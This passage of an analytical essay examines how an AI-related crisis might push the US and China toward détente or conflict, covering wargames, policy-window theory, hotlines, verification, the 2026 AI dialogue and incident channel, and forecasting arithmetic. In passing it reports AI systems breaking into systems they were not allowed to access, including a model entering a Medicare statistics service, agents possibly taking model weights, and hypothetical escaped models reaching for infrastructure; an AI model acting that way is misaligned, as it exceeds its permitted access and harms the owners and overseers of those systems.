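Designers also decide what kind of crisis the players face. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control over AI, so the facts of their scenario favoured cooperation. In a July 2026 exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, members of the US House of Representatives considered how to respond to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). If the lawmakers knew from the start that China was attacking, the question that divided RAND's players never came up. A count of the exercises that end in cooperation would therefore reflect the designers' interests more than the likelihood of cooperation in a real crisis.

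The lack of real stakes could bias the results in either direction. Players can recommend a strike knowing that nobody will die, but they can also recommend working with China without facing angry voters or a hostile Congress. They decide within two hours, whereas Kennedy's advisers argued for most of a week, and some changed their minds, before he announced the blockade of Cuba.

A better test would put Chinese and American players in separate rooms after the same cyberattack. The Americans would send a message blaming a rogue AI, and the Chinese players would have to decide whether to believe it. Former officials might be more willing to take part than serving ones, who would risk showing the other side how their government makes such decisions.

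## What has to be in place before a crisis for it to end in agreement?

Players in RAND's rogue-AI exercise wanted a back channel to Beijing that officials had set up in advance. The political scientist John Kingdon had a more general version of this idea. In the late 1970s he interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about American health and transport policy. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why a proposal that has stalled for years can suddenly pass.

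Kingdon thought that three things happen more or less separately: some people notice problems, others work on proposals, and the political mood changes for its own reasons, such as an election. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens and action becomes possible for a short time. A disaster can open a window, and so can a scheduled event, like the renewal of a law. The window closes when the public loses interest or officials feel they have done something. There is rarely time to write a new proposal before then, so advocates attach one they already have to whatever problem is getting attention.

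Kingdon studied one country's domestic policy, but an agreement between rivals needs a policy window to open in both capitals at the same time, which must be much rarer. Officials also keep hostile proposals ready. They were already preparing the chip rule that followed the Nvidia scandal within days. If American officials had detailed plans for sabotage and only a vague idea for a joint investigation, they would be more likely to choose sabotage after a frightening AI accident.

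### A line that somebody answers

A working channel matters most when an accident looks like an attack. Suppose an American model breaks into the control system of a Chinese port. If Washington can tell Beijing within the hour that nobody ordered the break-in and that engineers are shutting the model down, Chinese commanders have a reason to wait. An article in Lawfare describes another hypothetical case, in which China learns that an AI from a third country is gathering money and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might then have only minutes to act together.

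The United States and China already have telephone lines, one from 1998 and a military one from 2008, but they don't use them reliably in emergencies. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) looks at a better model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Their staff work around the clock and mostly exchange standard notices about arms control agreements. Because the messages are routine, sending one is not a concession. In November 2024, when relations were about as bad as they had been since the Cold War, Russia used the centers to warn Washington shortly before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine.

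In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend talks on AI incidents that draw on the 1998 maritime agreement. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something by attending. The maritime meetings are a mixed precedent because China suspended them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, though they later resumed.

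### People who know each other

An official who knows a counterpart personally can better judge whether a strange message is sincere, and can suggest an idea that neither government wants in writing. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, and some of it contradicts the claim. By October 1962, Robert Kennedy had met the Soviet intelligence officer Georgi Bolshakov dozens of times, and Moscow used that trusted contact to pass on false assurances that it was sending Cuba only defensive weapons.

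American and Chinese experts have met since 2019 in a dialogue on AI and security run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. But officials change jobs, and governments reorganise. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the last AI talks, in 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now leads the American side, and he at least knows the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, from trade negotiations.

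Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with some role in governing advanced AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for the diplomacy. A Chinese official with an urgent warning might not know which one to call.

### A draft that is ready

In the best-known cases where an agreement followed a scare, drafts existed before the scare. The United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed better links between their leaders before the Cuban missile crisis, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents before Chernobyl. Drafts probably matter less than these cases suggest, because somebody has usually drafted something, and historians pay less attention to the drafts that nobody took up.

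The emergency line for AI remained only an idea for several years. When American and Chinese leaders met in Woodside, California, in 2023, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about creating one, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But when the two governments sent delegations to Switzerland the next year, the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The Americans wanted to create the line but had no willing partner.

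### Checking a rival without spying on it

A limit on weapons is easiest to check when the weapon looks unlike anything else and has no civilian use. A satellite can count missile silos without revealing how the missiles work. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, contrasts silos with a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. To find out which one it is producing, an inspector has to go inside, and may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

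Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue, in the collection by Perry World House and RAND, that governments can hide military AI work behind civilian work because the same algorithms can manage a supply chain or coordinate a swarm of attack drones. An inspection thorough enough to find the military work might also expose the country's algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

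A scare may make both leaders want an agreement more, but an inspector who enters a data centre afterwards could still learn the same secrets as before. If the scare also makes war seem more likely, generals may guard those secrets more closely.

Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying makes each side restrict access, which leaves doubts about cheating. Opponents at home use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better technology can add to the problem, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also reveal, from the same records, how often a laboratory runs experiments.

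How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political choice, so a scare could in principle lead leaders to accept more. Daley points out that the numbers of inspections under dispute in early 1963, when Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three, did not come from technical experts. Frightened leaders might have settled on a number in between, but even the Cuban missile crisis did not make Kennedy accept much more doubt or Khrushchev much more access.

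Governments could reduce the need for inspections by agreeing to less demanding terms. Daley considers a deal in which each side declares any training run above a set size, without limiting how powerful the models may become. This would suit two countries that mainly want to avoid surprises, but a leader who expects a short lead to become permanent would refuse. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry distinctive markers or use separate hardware. That could help a commander tell an attack drone from a civilian one, but it would do much less to expose a secret training run.

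States have also kept to informal limits without a binding treaty, as *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out. In the weeks after an accident, such a mutual promise is more realistic than a full inspection system, which experts would need to have tested long beforehand. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used much of this work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Inspection methods for AI would be needed sooner, so Daley recommends short rounds of testing that could begin with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

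### Finding out what happened

Two governments are unlikely to agree on a remedy while one suspects sabotage. In RAND's exercises, the American players wanted opposite things depending on who was responsible for the crisis. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Perry World House and RAND, considers better attribution clearly desirable. The ability to trace an attack threatens only a country that planned to attack in secret, whereas preparing to retaliate can alarm a rival because it requires the ability to attack.

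When an AI accident happens, the information about it is usually held by a company. Al-Sayed thinks this is the main weakness of the nuclear model, in which governments report on weapons they control themselves. A hotline is of little use if the government learns about an accident months late. In the United States, companies share their models with the government voluntarily, and some of the break-ins of 2026 became known only because the developers reported them. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, and newspapers were writing about it in September.

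### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The diplomacy of 2026 is a partial test of these conditions. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and on 19 May a Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The last official AI dialogue had taken place in May 2024, a gap that Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) called remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. By 21 July, five people had told Reuters that Bessent would lead talks in September (Quartz, 2026).

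Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. He kept chip controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not accept it immediately, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), treats the AI talks as part of consultations on trade.

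Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its version of the results late on the last evening, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
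| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts are nearly identical, so officials probably negotiated them line by line. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference is only in name for now, but it could matter if an official later took "super intelligence" in its usual sense and decided that an accident with an ordinary model did not count.

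Neither passage defines an incident. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By then Bessent had said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. He also expected the talks to cover safety checks before a model's release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary did not mention these subjects.

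Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the governments still had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. At the meeting on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Describing the understanding on military AI afterwards, Bessent told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but he also said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as AsiaOne reported.

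The first version would cover a ship's automatic defences against missiles, while the second might not. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. In September, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had urged the two countries to define "meaningful human control" so that they could not use the same words to justify different practices.

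### Alarm or the calendar?

Ordinary diplomacy produced the dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed to it in May, when neither government faced an emergency over AI and two months before news of AI break-ins began to accumulate. Worry about an AI breakthrough may still have helped, since the newspaper report on the May talks cites it as a cause.

The channel is harder to explain, because officials had discussed the idea since 2023 but Bessent made his proposal at the height of a public scare. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes how American lawmakers were already proposing an emergency "kill switch" for AI or a halt to its development. That month the heads of several AI companies also called for stricter regulation.

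Neither government seemed persuaded by the alarm. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called the warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Both softened their tone before the summit. The scare probably made a channel more attractive to announce, because a channel responded to public concern without slowing either country's AI companies. Without the scare, the two governments would probably still have held their dialogue, but they might have spent another year discussing a channel.

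The false AI-written report about a Chinese ship came closer to a crisis. The American military prepared to intercept the ship in the spring, but CNN did not reveal the report until 18 September, two days before Bessent's proposal. The report may have worried officials in private and influenced them before then, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

The 2026 agreement fits Kingdon's theory fairly well, except that the policy window was mostly scheduled. Three summits in seven months gave officials deadlines, and an emergency line was a modest, familiar proposal that both leaders could accept. Two weeks before the September summit, experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had published more demanding ideas, including a ban on autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command networks. Neither government had publicly endorsed these ideas by the week before the summit, according to *US,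 China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

### Silence and seat belts

Sceptics doubt that Beijing would answer in an emergency, since it refused American calls during the balloon incident of 2023. One explanation is that Beijing stayed silent to show anger, in which case a new AI hotline would give it another way to do so. Another, which Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University emphasises, is that Chinese officials do not want to talk to Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which she thinks may take "days if not longer".

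If Freeman is right, a faster line would not help, because the delay comes before anyone picks up the phone. Leaders could instead authorise duty officers in advance to send a few simple messages. Jiang's proposal for a military hotline suggests what these might be: that an AI operation was an accident, that nobody authorised it, or that the government is still investigating. Advance authorisation would help less if the silence was deliberate.

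An unanswered hotline could also be worse than none, because once two governments have promised to warn each other, silence after an AI attack looks like guilt. Even a prompt answer might not settle the matter, since a government that had ordered the attack could call it an accident. The answer would need supporting evidence, such as records of what the model had done, and sharing those could expose secrets.

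Another objection is that safety measures encourage people to take risks. Chinese officials and scholars have compared rules for military encounters to a seat belt that lets the driver speed, meaning that the rules would make the United States more comfortable patrolling near China's coast. A president might likewise approve a dangerous AI deployment because a phone call could limit the damage. There is little direct evidence that emergency lines have this effect. The United States put its forces on worldwide alert in October 1973, when the hotline was ten years old, so the line did not prevent risk-taking, but it is much harder to show that it caused any.

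The more likely problem is that the two governments use the channel as a substitute for limits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). If another accident alarms the public, either government could point to the channel as proof that it has acted. Kingdon thought a policy window can close because people feel they have dealt with the problem.

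### The first real warning

The first use of the channel would show how long each side takes to answer, whether the official who answers can do more than take a message, and whether a government will report its own failure. A government risks little by asking about a rival's model, but admitting that one of its own country's models has escaped gives the rival embarrassing information and perhaps a technical clue. The most revealing first message would therefore be a quick report of an accident that the other government could not have discovered alone. Such a report would also mean that the company had told its own government in time.

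The reply would matter just as much. If Beijing reported an escaped model and Washington responded with help, or at least with questions, Chinese officials would have a reason to call again, but they probably would not if Washington leaked the report and tightened chip controls.

A minor incident while relations were good would be a weak test of the channel between the two governments, because Beijing has tended to cut off contact when relations were bad. The governments might also keep the channel's first use secret. Outsiders could still learn something if a serious accident became public and they found out that nobody had used the channel.

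## How can a forecaster put numbers on a crisis branch?

A forecaster usually has to commit to a forecast before any such warning arrives. The task is easier when split into three questions: how likely a crisis is this year, where relations would go after one, and where they would go without one. The forecaster can then combine the answers with simple arithmetic.

### Events that outsiders can score

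The definitions have to be strict enough that two people who disagree about China would still agree on what happened. A forecaster could classify relations every 31 December by applying three rules in order. If either government used force or an openly destructive cyberattack against the other during the year, the state is conflict. If neither did, but both have named the offices that staff an incident channel and held an official AI meeting in the past six months, the state is détente. Everything else counts as a race, so every year fits a category, though some years will count as a race when neither side is hurrying.

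Without such rules, forecasters could disagree even about how to classify 2026. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the May summit. One forecaster might therefore record a year of détente, while another might record a race because of November's chip rule. Under the rules above, the year counts as a race unless the two governments announce before it ends who staffs the channel.

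A crisis is harder to score because it depends on what leaders perceive. A forecaster could instead count a crisis if, within 30 days of an event, either government puts forces on higher alert or publicly threatens force, and cites the event as the reason. This test would miss a crisis that both sides kept secret.

Some published questions define the trigger by its result. *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026*, a question on the play-money site Manifold, stood at 18% in December 2025. To resolve yes, it required a single event that directly caused several major AI developers to put much more effort into alignment. An accident that everyone ignored wouldn't count, so the question can't help estimate how often people ignore accidents.

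The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) defined the event separately from its political effects. The question covered attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. Credible reports had to describe the attack as AI-enabled, and a government, large security company or similar body had to link it to a state. The attack also had to disrupt operations, for instance through an outage of two hours or losses above $1 million. Pure espionage did not count. A mistaken attribution still counted if it was a formal assessment made with reasonable confidence. This suits crisis forecasting because leaders act on what they believe at the time.

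The question opened on 19 December 2025, and 67 people made 327 forecasts. Their final combined estimate was 4%, and the question resolved No. Hardly any time remained before closing when that estimate was recorded, so it is not an estimate of the risk over six months. The single result is also weak evidence of the forecasters' skill, since a forecast of 20% would have been on the right side too.

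### How likely is the trigger?

The five US–China incidents since 1995 described earlier give a rough starting point of about one every six years, or 16% a year, though some of them were not crises in the strict sense. No crisis over AI has happened yet, so a forecaster could estimate the chance of one with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, then divides the first by the second. With no crises in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, the rule gives 1/6, or 17% a year. Starting the count in 2016 gives about 8%, so the rule is useful only for avoiding an estimate of zero.

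Forecasting sites offer estimates for particular triggers, but often for events much larger or smaller than a US–China crisis. On the Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), 84 forecasters put a 1% chance on observers widely blaming an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in any G20 country by the end of 2024. The question resolved No. RAND's threshold was much lower, and a two-hour power cut in Argentina could have met it even if neither the US nor China was involved.

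The chance that an event happens also differs from the chance that anyone confirms it. In September 2026, 14 Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the agents in July's Hugging Face break-in had taken any of OpenAI's model weights. The chance that they took some could be higher, because investigators might never find out. A forecaster would then multiply the chance of the theft by the chance that a government discovers it and the chance that leaders come to expect fighting.

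### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to show the method. Relations start in a race, and the chance of a crisis within the year is 30%, nearly twice the historical rate. After a crisis, the year ends in a race with a chance of 65%, in détente with 25% and in conflict with 10%. Without a crisis, the chances are 92%, 7% and 1%. Applied to 1,000 imagined years, they give:

| | Years | Race | Détente | Conflict |
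|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 300 | 195 | 75 | 30 |
| No crisis | 700 | 644 | 49 | 7 |
| All years | 1,000 | 839 | 124 | 37 |

The forecast for the end of the year is therefore 83.9% race, 12.4% détente and 3.7% conflict. The détente figure is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 7%.

The two rows are the hardest part to estimate because each year either has a crisis or does not, so forecasters can observe only one of the two outcomes. Metaculus once ran a pair of questions with this structure. Eleven forecasters put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 1% if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and at 5% if it did not. Metaculus judged that the condition had been met, so it resolved the first question No and annulled the second, which means the 5% forecast can never be scored.

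A few live forecasts are relevant to the crisis row. In *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus question collection, 34 forecasters gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. For the détente column, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project in which professional forecasters estimate whether proposed confidence-building measures would succeed.

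Anyone who wants the détente column to mean a binding limit on AI should use much smaller numbers. In June 2026, 144 Metaculus forecasters gave 9% to a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. To turn a chance *q* over *n* years into a yearly one, the formula is

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*n*)

A 9% chance over the remaining two and a half years is about 4% a year, a third of the 12.4% in the example. At about the same time, 110 forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 5% chance of a treaty limiting AGI before 2030, although that question allowed a year longer. Some of the gap may come from the different groups of forecasters, but a treaty is also harder to reach than an agreement.

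The conflict column is just as sensitive to wording. Another Manifold question, *Will any country threaten or commit an act of aggression due to* an AI race before 2030, stood at 59%. That figure isn't directly comparable to 3.7% a year, because the question covers every country and counts threats. It is also weak evidence, because very few people had traded on the question.

### Looking back from the treaties

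In the example, 75 of the 300 crises, or 25%, led to détente. Those 75 account for about 60% of the 124 moves to détente. A historian who collected only the agreements would find a crisis before most of them, and might conclude that crises usually bring rivals together, because the collection omits the 225 crises that produced no agreement.

Even 60% overstates the role of crises. If crisis years would otherwise have gone like the rest, 7% of them would have ended in détente anyway, which is 21 of the 75. Crises would then account for the remaining 54, or 44% of all moves to détente. This assumes that crises happen at random, but real ones cluster in tense years, when détente might have been less likely to begin with. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between the rows.

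Looking back over several years for a crisis that could have caused a treaty makes the error worse. If crises had a 30% chance of occurring each year and no effect on treaties, 83% of treaties would still have at least one crisis in the five years before them (1 − 0.7⁵).

Looking back from wars misleads in the other direction. In the example, 30 of the 37 conflicts (about 81%) follow a crisis, but nine in ten crises do not end in conflict. Someone who reads only about 1914 or only about the test ban could describe that case accurately and still be badly wrong about the next crisis.

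### Which guess matters most?

Halving and then doubling each input, with the race column absorbing the difference, shows how much the forecast depends on it:

| Input | Détente at year's end | Conflict at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis (30%) | 9.7% to 17.8% | 2.4% to 6.4% |
| Détente after a crisis (25%) | 8.7% to 19.9% | No change |
| Détente without a crisis (7%) | 10.0% to 17.3% | No change |
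| Conflict after a crisis (10%) | No change | 2.2% to 6.7% |
| Conflict without a crisis (1%) | No change | 3.4% to 4.4% |

The crisis row matters most for both outcomes but has the least evidence behind it. Studying how Washington and Beijing behave during a crisis would probably improve the forecast more than estimating the frequency of crises more exactly.

A forecaster who changes one input at a time can miss the worst combinations. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate to war, and it could plausibly make crises more frequent too. If both the chance of a crisis and the chance of conflict after one doubled, the yearly risk of conflict would rise from 3.7% to 12.4%, far more than if only one of them doubled.

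A forecaster can also look for early evidence that would change the most important input. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on a broader question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In an eight-week project, eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI proposed indicators, mostly resolving by 2030, that would shift their estimates the most. For a crisis branch, a good indicator might be how long Beijing takes to answer the incident channel after a minor accident. An answer within an hour should lower the estimate of conflict after a crisis, while another announcement of talks should hardly change it.

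### Different crises, different rows

A single crisis row averages over several kinds of trigger. The version below, which also uses invented numbers, splits the 30% among four kinds of trigger and gives the same overall figures. For simplicity, it allows only one crisis a year.

| Trigger | Yearly chance | Race | Détente | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed spying | 12% | 75% | 20% | 5% |
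| Military clash | 6% | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Capability surprise | 6% | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| AI accident | 6% | 50% | 45% | 5% |

If accidents became twice as common and spying crises half as common, the yearly chance of a crisis would still be 30%, but détente would follow 30% of crises instead of 25%. A forecaster who kept using the old 25% average would underestimate the chance of détente after a crisis.

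Even these rows may be too coarse. Because blame mattered so much to the players in the exercise run by Smith and colleagues, the accident row should separate accidents that both governments accept as accidents from those that one of them takes for sabotage. The second kind may belong closer to the military clash.

### The second crisis

Many scenarios follow a single crisis and stop when it ends. If the chance of a crisis is 30% a year, the chance of at least one in five years is 83% and the chance of at least two is 47%, so more than half of the five-year periods that contain a crisis would contain another.

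Repeating the worked example over five years also shows how small yearly risks add up. By the end, there is a 42% chance that relations have stayed in a race throughout, a 45% chance that their first move out of it was to détente, and a 13% chance that it was to conflict. A forecaster who finds 13% implausibly high would need to lower the inputs. Modeling what happens after the first move requires more rows, because détente can collapse and a conflict can end.

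The first crisis may also change the odds of a second. If a first crisis that settled nothing raised the chance of another the following year from 30% to 45%, the risk of conflict that year would rise from 3.7% to about 5%. If it instead frightened leaders into being careful and the chance fell to 15%, the risk would be just over 2%. History supports both patterns, so the forecast is worth running both ways. The crisis row could change too, since a government that felt humiliated the first time may bargain harder.

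### When there is little time left

A crisis can produce a treaty only if enough time remains to negotiate one. Suppose a limit on AI development takes two years to negotiate and would be useless once either country has AGI. If AGI is ten years away, a crisis in any of the next eight years would be early enough, and the chance of at least one is 94%. If AGI is three years away, only a crisis in the first year would be early enough, and the chance is 30%. A report written under the Bristol AI Safety Centre addresses the similar question of whether a "risk awareness moment" in the United States and China can come before an agreement is too late to reduce the danger much.

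*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time to calm crises and negotiate agreements, especially on nuclear risk. Fast progress might also bring more frequent crises, which would partly make up for the lost years. But fast progress favours measures officials can finish in months, such as a duty to report accidents, over those that need new inspection methods. A forecaster with a short AI timeline should therefore move some probability from treaties to channels, and some to no agreement.

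### Stories that feel too likely

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would also suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to believe.

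Forecasters can make the same mistake with AI scenarios. Suppose spies steal a model, the victim notices, it blames the right country, the president retaliates and the rival then offers a treaty. If each step has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 17%. But multiplying can also make a treaty look too unlikely, because it counts only one route to it. The forecaster has to add the chances of the other routes, including routine ones such as scheduled summits.

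It helps to fix the possible endings before writing any stories. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, began a joint exercise by setting out four possible states of the world in 2030, then combined these with probabilities from professional forecasters and subject experts. An author who starts from a single ending tends to pick whichever trigger leads there most easily, as RAND's team seems to have done when it added an accident to "The Corked Bottle". To guard against this, one person can write the opening and ask several others to continue it without seeing the intended ending. If a theft leads to a treaty in one version and to tighter chip controls in the other five, the treaty may still be possible, but the author should no longer treat it as the natural result.
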